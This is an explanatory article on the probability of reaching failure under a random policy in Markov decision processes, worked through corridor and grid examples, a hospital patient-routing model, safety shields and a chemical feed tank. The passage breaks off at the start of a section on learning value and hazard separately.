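# The probability of reaching failure under a random policy as a measure of hazard

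## Failure states, policies and the chance of failing

The random-policy hazard of a state is the probability that a system starting there will end in failure if it chooses its actions at random. It measures how dangerous a situation is without assuming a particular controller. A robot one step from the top of a staircase has a high hazard because a few random moves can take it over the edge, while a robot in the middle of the room has a low one. The same calculation gives the hazard under other rules for choosing actions, such as a trained controller or one that only avoids failure, and the result may be very different.

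Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, have worked with this quantity for decades. So have researchers in probabilistic verification, who compute the chance that a model of a system ever enters a given set of states. Both groups mostly use other names for it. It is still in use. For example, the experiments in *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control* (2026) use RE-SPO, an algorithm that estimates the probability of a future constraint violation, as a benchmark.

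Both fields describe the system as a Markov decision process. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) defines one by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, the actions available in each state, and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after the agent takes an action. The agent chooses actions according to a policy, which is separate from the process and gives the probability of each available action in each state. Failure states are those the system must not enter, and an episode ends if it enters one.

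A corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5, illustrates most of what follows. Cell 0 is the failure state and cell 5 is a safe exit, and the episode ends when the agent reaches either. In cells 1 to 4 the agent steps left or right, and the step always succeeds, so the policy is the only source of randomness. *Random walks and electric networks* (Doyle and Snell, 2000) describes this old example as a man wandering along Madison Avenue, with a bar at one end and his home at the other.

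### The definition and the recursion

Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, define the hazard of a state s under a policy π as

h(s) = P(some state in the sequence s₀, s₁, s₂, … is a failure state, given s₀ = s),

where π picks the actions that generate the sequence. (They call it risk, and their main application was a chemical feed tank.) A failure state scores 1 and a safe terminal state scores 0. Everywhere else the score depends on the policy.

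To compute it, look one step ahead. The agent takes some action, lands in some next state, and from there has that state's hazard:

h(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) · Σₜ P(t|s,a) · h(t),

with a running over the available actions and t over the possible next states. In the corridor with equal chances this becomes h(x) = ½h(x−1) + ½h(x+1), so each cell's score is the average of its two neighbours' scores. A straight line has that property. The line that starts at 1 in cell 0 and reaches 0 in cell 5 gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2.

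Doyle and Snell show that no other set of numbers fits. The difference between any two solutions also has the averaging property, and it is zero at both ends. If its largest value occurred at an interior cell, both neighbours would have to share that value, then their neighbours, and so on to the end of the corridor, where the value is zero. The same goes for the smallest value, so the difference is zero throughout. They use the argument again to show that the walk ends. The chance of wandering for ever also has the averaging property and is zero at both ends, so it is zero everywhere.

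The formula is different when the policy is more likely to step in one direction than the other. If the agent steps right with probability p and left with probability q, and r = q/p, then the hazard from cell x is (rˣ − r⁵)/(1 − r⁵), by a result in Doyle and Snell. For example, if p is 0.9 and q is 0.1, r is 1/9.

| Policy | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left or right, equal chances | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
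| Right nine times in ten | 0.11 | 0.012 | 0.0014 | 0.0001 |
| Always right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Making the random policy favor one direction changes the ratios between the cells' scores as well as the scores themselves. Cell 1 is a third more dangerous than cell 2 when left and right steps are equally likely, but nine times as dangerous when nine steps in ten go right. If the policy always steps in the same direction, the agent's position doesn't affect its chance of failing.

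Geibel and Wysotzki also define the hazard of an action in a state as the probability of reaching failure if the agent takes that action once and then follows the policy. If the policy steps left or right with equal probability, stepping left from cell 1 has hazard 1 and stepping right has hazard 0.6, so the hazard of cell 1 is their average, 0.8. This version is more useful for choosing actions, though its values are still correct only if the agent returns to the old policy after that one step.

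Ordinary reinforcement learning can estimate hazard if we add one extra state, which the agent enters after any episode ends. Moving from a failure state into the extra state carries a penalty of 1, and every other move carries a penalty of 0. An episode's total penalty is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not, so the expected total penalty is the probability of failure, which is the hazard. The penalty applies on leaving the failure state, not on entering it, so that an episode that begins in a failure state is also scored correctly. Any method that learns expected sums of rewards can therefore learn hazards from experience, without a model of the system.

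The identity holds only if the sum is undiscounted. Many learning algorithms multiply rewards by a factor below 1 for each step of delay, and Geibel and Wysotzki consider a discounted version because it makes their algorithm's convergence easier to guarantee. The discounted value is never larger than the true hazard. With a factor of 0.9, the fair corridor's scores fall to about 0.62, 0.37, 0.21 and 0.09, which still rank the cells correctly but no longer equal the chance of failing.

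When the model is known, hazards can also be computed by iteration. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) describes the procedure for the highest reachable probability, which starts with 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else and applies the recursion repeatedly. For a single policy, the recursion averages over the actions instead of taking the highest value. After k rounds, the values are the exact hazards over a horizon of k steps. In the fair corridor, three rounds give 0.625, 0.25, 0.125 and 0, which are well below the values for an unlimited horizon.

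Starting from 0 matters because the recursion can have more than one solution. If a policy steps right in cell 1 and left in cell 2, the agent moves between the two cells forever and never fails, but the recursion only requires h(1) = h(2), so any shared value satisfies it. The correct hazard is the smallest solution, which is 0 here. Brázdil and colleagues state this rule for the maximal probability, and it also holds for a single policy.

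A state has a score only if two conditions hold. First, the policy must be fixed. Brázdil and colleagues explain that a decision process has no probabilities over its future paths until a policy turns it into a Markov chain. Second, the state must contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. Suppose a sensor in the corridor reports only whether the cell number is odd or even. "Odd" then covers cell 1 and cell 3, with hazards 0.8 and 0.4, and the right figure depends on how the agent got there. Geibel and Wysotzki had this problem with a tank controller that could see only the clock, and they restored the missing information by adding the controller's past actions to the state.

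### The lowest and the highest hazard

A state's minimal and maximal hazards are the lowest and highest hazards that any policy can achieve from that state, so they don't depend on choosing one policy. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) defines the minimal and maximal probabilities of reaching a given state. Replacing the average over actions in the recursion with the smallest value gives the minimal hazard, and using the largest gives the maximal hazard. In cells 1 to 4 of the corridor, the minimal hazard is 0 and the maximal hazard is 1.

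A policy that always takes the same action in the same state is enough to reach either of these extremes. *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2020) cites this as a classical result and adds that linear programming finds both values in polynomial time.

Random-policy hazard always lies between the lowest and highest chances of failing over all policies, because the policy that gives every action an equal chance is one of those policies. The recursion gives the same result at each state, since an average over actions lies between the smallest and largest of the values averaged.

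How much the gap matters depends on what makes the choices. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (D'Argenio, Legay and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a virus in a computer network. If the virus spreads from node to node with known probabilities, a target node has a single probability of infection. If the virus can choose which node to infect next, that probability might be close to certain or very low, depending on its choices, and a purely random model captures neither extreme.

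Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, call a state irrecoverable if it is not yet a failure but every sequence of actions leads to one. Their example is a car that has not hit the pedestrian ahead but is too close and too fast to stop in time, even if it brakes at once. The minimal hazard in such a state is 1, so the random-policy hazard is also 1. Other authors call such a state a dead-end.

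The converse does not hold, and this is probably the most important weakness of the random score over an unlimited horizon. Suppose the safe exit in cell 5 is replaced by a wall, so that a step right from cell 5 leaves the agent where it is. An agent that always steps right is then safe forever, but one that steps at random eventually falls into cell 0 with probability 1, wherever it starts. The minimal hazard is therefore 0 in every cell, while the random-policy hazard is 1 in every cell and cannot distinguish between them. Over a finite horizon, the random-policy hazard again differs from cell to cell.

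An intermediate score is also ambiguous. Cell 1 of the original corridor has a random-policy hazard of 0.8, which a suitable policy can reduce to 0. A machine that breaks down with probability 0.8 whichever button the operator presses has the same score, but no policy can reduce its hazard. Distinguishing the two requires the minimal hazard. In a finite system, a random score below 1 by itself proves only that some policy has a chance of avoiding failure. A score of 0 over an unlimited horizon proves that no policy can fail, because random action has a positive probability of trying any given finite sequence of actions.

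### Two meanings of "random policy"

So far the agent has tossed a coin at every step. But "a random policy" can also mean one fixed rule that the agent draws at random from the set of all rules and then follows without further coin tosses. The two readings give different probabilities of reaching failure.

In the corridor, a fixed rule assigns "left" or "right" to each of cells 1 to 4, so there are sixteen possible rules. An agent that starts in cell 1 fails only if the rule has "left" for that cell, as half of the rules do. If the rule has "right" for cell 1 and "left" for cell 2, the agent moves back and forth between the two cells forever. An agent that starts further along fails only if its starting cell and every lower-numbered cell have "left". The chances of failure from cells 1 to 4 are therefore 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625 when one rule is drawn at random and kept, compared with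 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 when the direction is drawn again at each step.

From cell 1, seven rules in sixteen avoid failure only by looping, and just one in sixteen reaches the safe exit at cell 5. Geibel and Wysotzki note that the chance of reaching a goal is one minus the hazard only if every episode ends in a goal or a failure.

The two sets of numbers differ because an agent can return to a cell. An agent that flips a new coin at every step may turn right on its first visit to cell 1 and left on its second, while an agent with a fixed rule makes the same turn each time. The two readings agree if no state can occur twice. They also agree if the fixed rules may depend on the whole history, because no history repeats within an episode, so every choice is in effect a new draw.

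Abel, Allen and colleagues (2021), in *Bad-Policy Density*, calculate the share of fixed, deterministic rules whose expected return from the start state is at or below a chosen threshold. They propose this share as a measure of how hard a task is to learn, not how dangerous it is. If entering cell 0 of the corridor gives a reward of −1, all other rewards are zero, the threshold is −0.5 and there is no discounting, the bad-policy density is 0.5 from cell 1 and 0.25 from cell 2. These values equal the chance of failure under a randomly drawn rule, but the match depends on steps always succeeding. If every rule failed three times in ten, the drawn-rule hazard would be 0.3, while the bad-policy density would be zero because each rule's expected return would be −0.3, which is above the threshold.

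Counting also takes much more computation than finding the hazard with a new draw at each step, which needs only one linear equation per state. Abel and colleagues prove that computing the density exactly is NP-hard, so in practice no known method scales to large problems.

One of their experiments links the two readings. The agent starts in a corner of a grid four cells wide and three high, with a goal worth +1 and a lava cell worth −1. The "slip probability" is the chance that a uniformly random move replaces the one given by the agent's rule. At zero, the agent always follows a fixed rule. At one, every agent moves at random at every step. They estimated the density from 500 sampled rules and noted that even the uniformly random agent has only a small probability of reaching the lava.

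That can only be right for short episodes. The lava is four moves from the start, and the chance of reaching it in exactly four random moves is 2 in 256, under 1%. With no step limit, the recursion gives a 51/79 chance, or about 0.65, of ending in the lava rather than at the goal. A figure for random-policy hazard is therefore almost meaningless unless its horizon is stated.

Verification researchers distinguish choosing actions at random from choosing a policy, which they call a scheduler, at random. Legay, Sedwards and Traonouez (2013) point out in *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that a program which picks each action uniformly as it runs never follows one scheduler long enough to measure it. They instead derive each choice from a hash of the scheduler's identifying number and the history so far, so that a scheduler always makes the same choice after the same history.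 D'Argenio and colleagues use a small part of the simulation budget to test many schedulers and the rest to test the promising ones. Brázdil and colleagues warn that both uniform choice and sampled schedulers give only a lower bound on the maximal probability, so a low probability of failure under either method doesn't rule out a high one for an agent that deliberately seeks the failure state.

### Hazard and risk

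Hazard measures how often failure happens, regardless of how severe it is. *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations* (Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues, 2024) defines a Hazard Indicator, which adds up the chances of reaching each failure state within a few steps, and a Risk Indicator, which multiplies each chance by the severity of that failure before adding.

With a single failure state, or several with the same cost, risk is hazard multiplied by that cost. The distinction between risk and hazard matters when the costs differ. Suppose cell 5 of the corridor is a second failure instead of an exit. Reaching it scratches the machine, at a cost of 1, while reaching cell 0 wrecks the machine, at a cost of 100. If left and right moves are equally likely, the hazard is 1 in every cell because every episode ends in a failure. The risk is 80.2 from cell 1 and 20.8 from cell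 4.

The main reason not to use risk everywhere is that someone has to put a number on how bad each failure is. Geibel and Wysotzki give the example of a chemical plant that might explode. The return measures the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to measure the explosion in the same units when people may die. They also have a practical objection to the usual shortcut of a large penalty for failure: the agent will generally learn to avoid failing, but the penalty doesn't show how probable failure still is. With a separate hazard score, an operator can set a limit on that probability and maximise yield within it.

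The spread of the returns, which many financial measures of risk are based on, is also not a substitute for the probability of failure. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid world, a policy that headed for the failure states as fast as possible had no higher variance in its returns than one that headed for the goal.

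## A grid world and a hospital department scored by random actions

A reinforcement learning agent starts training with no information about its surroundings, so it chooses actions more or less at random. This does no damage in a simulator, but a single bad action can break a real robot. Random-policy hazard is a fair description of the danger at that stage, and Fiorino and colleagues designed their Hazard Indicator to use this. They calculate every state's score in advance, let the agent explore freely where the score is low, and restrict its choices where the score is high. They tried the method on a grid world and on a model of a hospital department, both small enough to check by hand.

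### The two indicators

Fiorino and colleagues write h(f|s) for the probability of getting from a state s to a failure state f in at most l steps. In this notation, with c(f) for the cost of each failure, the Hazard and Risk Indicators are:

H(s) = Σ h(f|s)

R(s) = Σ c(f) · h(f|s)

The printed formula for h doesn't quite match this wording. It gives the probability that the agent is in the failure state after exactly l steps. The two versions agree if an agent that fails stays in the failure state, but differ if it can leave. For example, an agent might start next to a failure square in an open grid, move in four directions with equal probability and be able to walk across the failure square. The probability that it is on that square after exactly three steps is 9/64, or 0.14, but the probability that it has been there at some point within those three steps is 0.328. An agent that starts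 two squares away would score 0 for three steps under the printed formula, because it can only be on the failure square after an even number of moves.

The worked example in the paper comes to 0.33, so the right reading is the probability of a first arrival within the limit. This reading also makes the sum meaningful, because an episode that stops at the first failure can end in only one failure state, and adding the probabilities gives the chance of failing at all. If the agent could continue from one failure state to another, the sum would count that episode twice and might exceed 1.

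On this interpretation, the Hazard Indicator is the hazard over a horizon of l steps, and the recursion used for the corridor computes it in l rounds. Fiorino and colleagues found that the indicator was less useful when l was large, much as an unlimited horizon gave every cell of the walled corridor the same score. They advise choosing l so that the score distinguishes the states around the failure states, but give no rule for finding that value.

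### Sixty squares and three steps

The grid has ten rows and six columns, both numbered from zero, and moving up lowers the row number. The first experiment has one failure square, at row 4 and column 2. The agent moves up, down, left or right with probability 1/4 each, and a move into the edge of the grid leaves it in place. The horizon is three steps.

The paper works out the score for the square at row 5 and column 2, directly below the failure square. Moving up fails immediately, which contributes 1/4. If the agent makes any other first move, it can't fail on the second step, but it can on the third, in five ways:

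- right, left, up
- right, up, left
- left, right, up
- left, up, right
- down, up, up

Each of these has probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. The total is 1/4 + 5/64 = 21/64, or 0.328. Fiorino and colleagues round 1/64 to 0.016 and so get 0.33. This small difference matters for one of their thresholds.

The other three neighbours of the failure square have the same score by symmetry. The four squares diagonal to it score 2/16, or 0.125, because each has two routes of two moves. A square two steps away in a straight line has only one such route and scores 1/16, or 0.0625. The one at the left edge scores an extra 1/64 because the agent can bump into the wall on its first move and still reach the failure square within three moves. Squares three moves away score 1/64 if they have one shortest route and 3/64 if they have three. The remaining 36 of the 59 safe squares score 0. The authors describe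 the map as bell-shaped.

A score of 0 means that no policy can reach failure within three steps, whereas with an unlimited horizon it means that no policy can ever reach failure. The positive scores apply only to an agent that chooses each of the four moves with equal probability.

The second experiment adds another failure square at row 7 and column 3, with the same penalty as the first. The highest scores are now between the two failure squares. For example, the square at row 5 and column 2 keeps its 21/64 from the old failure square and gains 3/64 from the new one, which is three moves away. Its score rises to 0.375. The square at row 6 and column 3, next to the new failure square, also scores 0.375.

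The third experiment gives the two failures different costs and uses the Risk Indicator. The text describes one cost as "one-third lower than the other", while the map's caption gives the square at row 7 a third of the cost of the square at row 4. If the larger cost is 1, the two squares that tied at 0.375 now score 0.34 and 0.16 by the caption's costs, or 0.36 and 0.27 by the text's. The square next to the higher-cost failure scores higher either way, but an agent with a fixed threshold could behave differently.

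### When most moves go up

The fourth experiment again has one failure square, but the agent moves up with probability 0.7 and in each of the other directions with probability 0.1. The grid is unchanged, so any change in the scores comes from the new probabilities.

From the square below the failure square, the agent fails immediately with probability 0.7. The four routes that include a step left and a step right each have probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007, and the route down, up, up has probability 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. The total is 0.777. The same method gives the other scores.

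| Square, relative to the failure square | Equal chances | 70% up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Directly below | 0.328 | 0.777 |
| Directly left or right | 0.328 | 0.129 |
| Directly above | 0.328 | 0.111 |
| Two below | 0.063 | 0.490 |
| Three below | 0.016 | 0.343 |
| Diagonally below | 0.125 | 0.140 |
| Diagonally above | 0.125 | 0.020 |

The four neighbours had equal scores and now differ by a factor of seven. A square three below the failure square is now more than twice as dangerous as one directly beside it, although it was about twenty times safer when every move was equally likely. A map made under one policy can therefore be badly wrong about where another policy is likely to fail.

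Fiorino and colleagues call the 70% a "systemic disturbance factor" but also describe it as a change in the distribution of actions. An agent that merely prefers to go up can change its preference, but if something like a strong wind moves it regardless of what it chooses, 0.777 is also the minimal hazard. As before, the score is the same in both cases.

### Using the score in training

To test the indicators in training, Fiorino and colleagues had an agent learn to get from the corner at row 0, column 0 to a target at row 9, column 4, near a failure square, in as few steps as possible. They used two standard algorithms, Monte Carlo control and one-step Q-learning. The first updates its estimates from the returns of complete episodes, and the second updates them after every move. Both kept their estimates in a table and chose actions by an epsilon-greedy rule, which usually takes the action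 that currently looks best and sometimes takes a random one.

When the score exceeds a threshold, the agent stops exploring freely and enters a guided mode that keeps it in squares with lower scores. Fiorino's doctoral dissertation, *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (2026), specifies that the threshold applies to the score of the agent's current state, and that guided mode steers the agent towards next states with lower scores.

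For the first grid, the thresholds were 0.12 and 0.33, depending on how close to the failure square the agent was allowed to go. Taken literally, a threshold of 0.33 would have no effect before the agent failed, because the highest score of any safe square is 0.328. The thresholds are probably the scores of the diagonal squares and the direct neighbours rounded to two decimals, with guided mode also triggered by a score equal to the threshold. If so, guided mode applies in the four squares next to the failure square at 0.33, and also in the four diagonal ones at 0.12.

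Either threshold would then prevent every failure, as long as moves always succeed, because the agent can enter the failure square only from its four neighbours, and guided mode is active in all four. The lower threshold gives a wider margin, but with gaps. The square two below the failure square scores only 0.0625, so an agent there is still exploring freely and can step up into the square next to failure, where guided mode takes over.

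Fiorino and colleagues report that adjusting the threshold reduced or eliminated the possibility of reaching a failure state, and that the agent still learned to reach the target in the minimum number of steps. They give no table for either result, no counts of failures with and without the indicator, no numbers of episodes and no comparison of how fast the agents learned. The safety claim is still credible for a grid this simple because it follows from the geometry, but it is unclear how much the guided mode speeds up or slows down learning.

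The geometry also shows that the size of the score mattered little. In a grid where moves always succeed, the rule "never step into the failure square" prevents failure just as well and needs no probabilities. A graded score is more useful when moves can go wrong, since the agent may then be safer two or three squares away, but the paper reports no failure counts for that case either.

The scores also stop measuring the agent's actual danger once it has learned something. As the paper notes, the agent's policy is close to uniform only early in training, while the map of scores stays fixed. If the agent has come to prefer going up, the square two below the failure square has a hazard nearer to 0.49 than to the 0.06 on the map. Even so, guided mode still prevents the failure in a grid without noise.

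### The nuclear medicine department

The second test uses a model from *An AI-empowered infrastructure for risk prevention during medical examination* (Shah, Naeem and colleagues, 2023). A patient in a nuclear medicine department receives an injection of a radioactive substance and later has a scan. The patient must go from reception to a waiting room, then to the injection room, then to a "hot" waiting room until the radiation reaches the right level, and finally to the diagnostic room. Nurses normally escort patients so that nobody enters the wrong room, but this exposes the nurses to radiation. Shah and colleagues proposed replacing the escort with a system that tracks the patient's phone over WiFi and sends messages about where to go next. A reinforcement learning agent chooses the messages.

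Their model has fourteen states. Eleven describe where the patient is and whether the injection has taken place, and the other three are end states: a safe exit, a "risk position" and a system failure. Fiorino and colleagues treat the last two as failures. They gave every message listed for a state the same probability and computed the Hazard Indicator for one step and then for two.

The table below gives these scores, recomputed from the published list of messages assuming that each message takes the patient to the state named in its label. The last column gives the scores for an unlimited horizon.

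| State | Situation of the patient | Messages that fail | One step | Two steps | No limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Admitted at reception | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 1 | In the waiting room, not injected | 0 of 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 2 | In the hot waiting room, not injected | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 3 | In the injection room | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Left the waiting room and came back | 1 of 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
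| 5 | In and out of the hot waiting room, not injected | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 6 | In the hot waiting room, injected | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 7 | In the waiting room, injected | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 8 | In and out of the waiting room, injected | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 9 | Injected, still in the hot waiting room | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | Under examination | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

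With a horizon of one step, a state's score is the share of its messages that lead directly to failure, and the eleven states have only four different scores, compared with eight when the horizon is two steps. Fiorino and colleagues describe the longer horizon as capturing "a wider spectrum of risk levels", and the recomputed scores are consistent with this. The largest change is in state 1, where a patient is sitting in the waiting room as planned. Its score rises from 0 to 0.50 because one of its two messages leads to state 4, and the only message listed for state 4 is a system failure.

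The score remains useful in this model even with an unlimited horizon, because no sequence of messages returns the patient to an earlier state and every episode soon ends. A newly admitted patient has a 90% chance of failure if the messages are random. The minimal hazard for that patient is 0, since the sequence 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 leads to the safe exit. The minimal hazard is also 0 in every other state except state 4, which is a dead end.

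### Why only the lower threshold prevented every failure

To train the agent in this model, Fiorino and colleagues used SARSA, which Shah and colleagues had also used. SARSA is similar to Q-learning, but it updates its estimates using the action the agent takes next instead of the action with the highest estimated value. They kept the horizon at one step and tried thresholds of 0.33 and 0.50. They report that the agent never reached failure during training with the 0.33 threshold. With 0.50, it still reached failure, but less often than in training without the indicator. The agent learned the same optimal policy as the original system. They again give no counts of failures or episodes.

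The difference comes from states 6 and 7 in the table. Each has one failing message out of three, so it scores 0.333, which is between the two thresholds. With the threshold at 0.50, an agent in either state keeps exploring freely, and a random choice there fails one time in three. The agent switches to guided mode in every state that has a failing message when the threshold is 0.33.

The states with a score of exactly 0.50 are less clear. If only scores strictly above the threshold count, the higher threshold has no effect on states 2, 5, 8 and 9 and applies only to state 4. There is nothing else to choose in state 4, so the higher threshold couldn't have reduced the failures. The reported reduction makes sense if scores equal to the threshold also count, which was also the more plausible reading in the grid.

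State 4 is harder to reconcile with the claim of completely safe training. State 1 has a one-step score of 0, so an agent there explores freely and may choose the message that leads to state 4. According to the table, the system failure then follows whatever the agent does. The claim can hold only if the model has a way out of state 4 that the table omits, or if the count of failures excludes that kind. The list of states does contain at least one slip, since Shah and colleagues describe a situation as state 4 in their text but list it as state 5 in their table.

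A two-step horizon would solve the problem, since state 1 then scores 0.50 and guided mode would steer the agent to the injection room. But with a threshold of 0.33, guided mode would then control every state on the way to the examination except reception, leaving the agent almost nothing to explore. Even with a one-step horizon, guided mode makes many of the decisions. If it picks the next state with the lowest score, it sends the patient from state 6 to the examination, from states 7 and 8 to the hot waiting room and from state 5 back to the waiting room. The agent can freely choose a message only in states 0, 1 and 3. It is unsurprising, then, that it learned the same optimal policy, and this result is weak evidence about larger problems, where a guide with a short horizon could lead the agent away from the best route.

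### The score depends on how actions are listed

In states 7 and 8, an injected patient is in the waiting room but should be in the hot waiting room. In each state, one message corresponds to the risk position. State 8 has one other message, which tells the patient to move to the hot waiting room. State 7 has two others that give the same instruction, one of which begins with a warning to be careful. So the one-step score is 1/2 for state 8 and 1/3 for state 7.

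The same thing happens with states 6 and 9. In both, an injected patient is in the hot waiting room and should go to the diagnostic room. State 9 has one message that says so and state 6 has two, with nearly the same wording. The scores are again 1/2 and 1/3.

If b of the n listed actions fail immediately, the one-step score is b/n. A designer can lower it as far as they like by adding harmless actions, or raise it by splitting a failing action into several versions. Neither change makes the department safer or more dangerous. The minimal hazard doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on the best action available, and listing that action twice makes no difference.

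If state 7 had one more harmless message, its score would be 1/4, below the threshold of 0.33. Guided mode would switch off there, and the agent would go back to choosing at random among four messages, one of which fails. The threshold that prevented every failure therefore works only as long as no state has a single failing message among four or more.

A square's score in the grid depends on which actions the agent can take. With up, down, left and right, a square next to failure scores 0.328. If the agent can also stay where it is, each action has probability 1/5 and the score falls to 0.288. (The agent can fail immediately, wait once and then fail, or fail on the third step in six ways, which gives 1/5 + 1/25 + 6/125.) The change is plausible, since the agent in a later grid world by Fiorino has exactly these five actions.

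The hospital list also mixes instructions, such as "please move to the diagnostic room", with reports of what has happened, such as "You are in a risk state". No sensible controller would choose to put a patient in a risk state, so these reports seem to represent patients who go astray. A random choice from the list would then mix the controller's decisions with the patient's mistakes. State 9 scores 1/2 because one of the two entries in its list is bad, not because half of such patients go to the wrong place. Estimating how often patients go wrong would require observing them, and neither paper bases its probabilities on such observations.

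### Does the indicator do without safety rules?

Fiorino and colleagues contrast their indicators with shielding, in which a separate component blocks or replaces an agent's unsafe actions. They argue that shields rely on predefined safety models, while the indicators work across different environments "without the need for specific safety rules". They also consider the indicators more versatile than reward shaping and constrained optimisation, which often have to be adapted to each task.

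The formula is the same for a robot in a grid and a patient in a hospital, and nobody has to specify by hand which actions are forbidden in each state. But the calculation still needs a lot of information. Someone has to list the failure states, and "this square is a failure" is already a safety rule. They also have to supply the probability of every transition, without which the probability of failure can't be calculated. The designer then chooses a horizon and a threshold, which differed between the two experiments, and for the Risk Indicator also assigns a cost to each failure.

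So the claim holds for the formula but not for the method as a whole. An agent that started without a model would have to discover the failure square by entering it, which is what the indicator is supposed to prevent. The paper's list of limitations includes the need for discrete, fully observable states and the growth of computation with the number of states, but not the need for a known model.

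The dissertation is more direct about this. Fiorino presents the Hazard Indicator in his section on shielding, as an example of how to specify a shield with probabilities. Among the limits of shielding he lists "Dependence on the model": if the model is wrong or incomplete, the shield may not keep the agent safe. He also considers shields unsuitable for agents that learn without a model. The 2024 paper had offered the indicator as an alternative to shielding, so this is a significant change of position, and the later one seems right. (Other shields judge an action by the lowest hazard that any policy can still achieve after it, which avoids the dependence on the list of actions but still needs the model.)

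His other example of a shield shows what the indicator would need in a more complicated problem. A tank holds up to 100 litres of water. Each second, between 0 and 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to reduce wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch. A designer can write these requirements as a formula in temporal logic, a language for statements about what must hold at all times or at the next step, and build a shield from that formula.

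The Hazard Indicator could not be computed from the same description, because the flow rates are given only as ranges. A shield designed for the worst case needs only those ranges, but calculating a probability of failure requires a probability for each rate within them. The water level and the valve's position also don't show how long ago the valve last moved, so to include the rule about the valve, the designer would have to add that time to the state and mark every premature switch as a failure. The designer would still have to think of the safety rule, but it would be part of the definition of the states instead of a separate formula.

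### Learning the filter from safe examples

Fiorino's own method addresses the dependence on a model by learning what is safe from examples. He trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, on sequences that never enter an unsafe state. The network assigns a probability to each available action based on the history of the episode. The agent may choose only actions whose probability is above a threshold, and it learns which of these to take through an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

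The first test used a five-by-five grid with two fixed traps and one that moved every three steps. The training data were 325 safe sequences of 25 steps from expert demonstrations. Fiorino then let an agent choose at random among the actions that the filter allowed, which directly measures hazard under a random policy restricted by the filter. In 50,000 episodes averaging about 16 steps, the agent never entered a trap. If the episodes are independent, this puts the hazard per episode below about 0.00006 with 95% confidence. A learning agent with the same filter also avoided every trap during 2,000 training episodes and found the shortest route.

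The second test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes in which the agent chose among fifteen insulin delivery rates. A reading was unsafe if blood glucose was below 70 or above 180 mg/dL. Here Fiorino does report counts with and without the filter. Over 1,083,000 training steps, the agent had 245,859 unsafe readings without it and 10,152 with it, a reduction of nearly 96%. These figures measure time spent in unsafe states, not the probability of ever reaching one, because an episode continues after an unsafe reading.

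This approach doesn't need an explicit model, but someone still has to know which states are failures. The diabetes data contain only sequences in which every reading is between 70 and 180, so selecting the data already requires a definition of failure. The examples also have to cover enough of the safe states. Fiorino points out that if the examples always avoid a square that is only sometimes dangerous, the filter will treat it as always dangerous.

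The scores again depend on the list of actions. The network's probabilities always add up to 1, so a safe action's probability depends on how many other actions are safe. It should be about 0.2 with five safe actions and about 0.33 with three. Fiorino set the threshold at 0.15 for five actions and at 0.05 for fifteen, in both cases a little below an equal share.

With thresholds like these, the filter always allows at least one action, even in a dead-end. If five probabilities add up to 1, at least one must be 0.2 or more, which is above the threshold of 0.15. With fifteen, at least one must be 0.067 or more, which is above 0.05. Fiorino notes that the set of allowed actions was never empty in his experiments and suggests that the nature of the environments may be part of the reason, but the arithmetic alone guarantees it. The Hazard Indicator handles dead-ends better because its score is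 1 if every action fails within the horizon, however many actions there are.

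## A chemical feed tank whose controller learns under a limit on failure

Fiorino's scores stayed fixed while the agent's policy changed. In Geibel and Wysotzki's method, the agent estimates the hazard of its own policy as it learns. It looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose hazard stays below a limit the user sets.

### The tank

The chemical feed tank in the experiments supplies a distillation column, which separates two substances. Two streams with random flow rates run into the tank, and the controller sets how fast liquid leaves it. The column works best at an outflow of 0.8, so at each step the controller receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between its outflow and 0.8. An episode has 16 steps, and at each step the controller chooses one of 21 outflow rates between 0.55 and 1.05.

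The level starts at 0.4 and changes at each step by a tenth of the difference between inflow and outflow. It must stay between 0.25 and 0.75. In the full version of the task, the concentration of one substance must also stay between 0.1 and 0.4 and that of the other between 0.6 and 0.9. Leaving any of these ranges is a failure and ends the episode.

The total inflow averages 1.8 in the first two steps, drops to 0.2 later in the episode and rises to 1.2 by the end. Each step's inflow has a standard deviation of 0.05, and neighbouring steps are closely correlated, so a run that begins with too much inflow usually continues that way.

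These figures are enough to estimate the hazard of two simple policies when only the level matters. A controller that always picks 0.8 never incurs a penalty, but the level rises to 0.74 on average after four steps and falls to 0.32 after fourteen. The chance that it is above 0.75 after four steps is about 0.30, and the chance that it is below 0.25 after fourteen is about 0.13. The two almost never happen in the same run, so their chances can be added, and the hazard is at least 0.43. A controller that picks among the 21 rates at random has the same average outflow but a more variable level, and its hazard is at least 0.55.

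### Learning value and hazard separately

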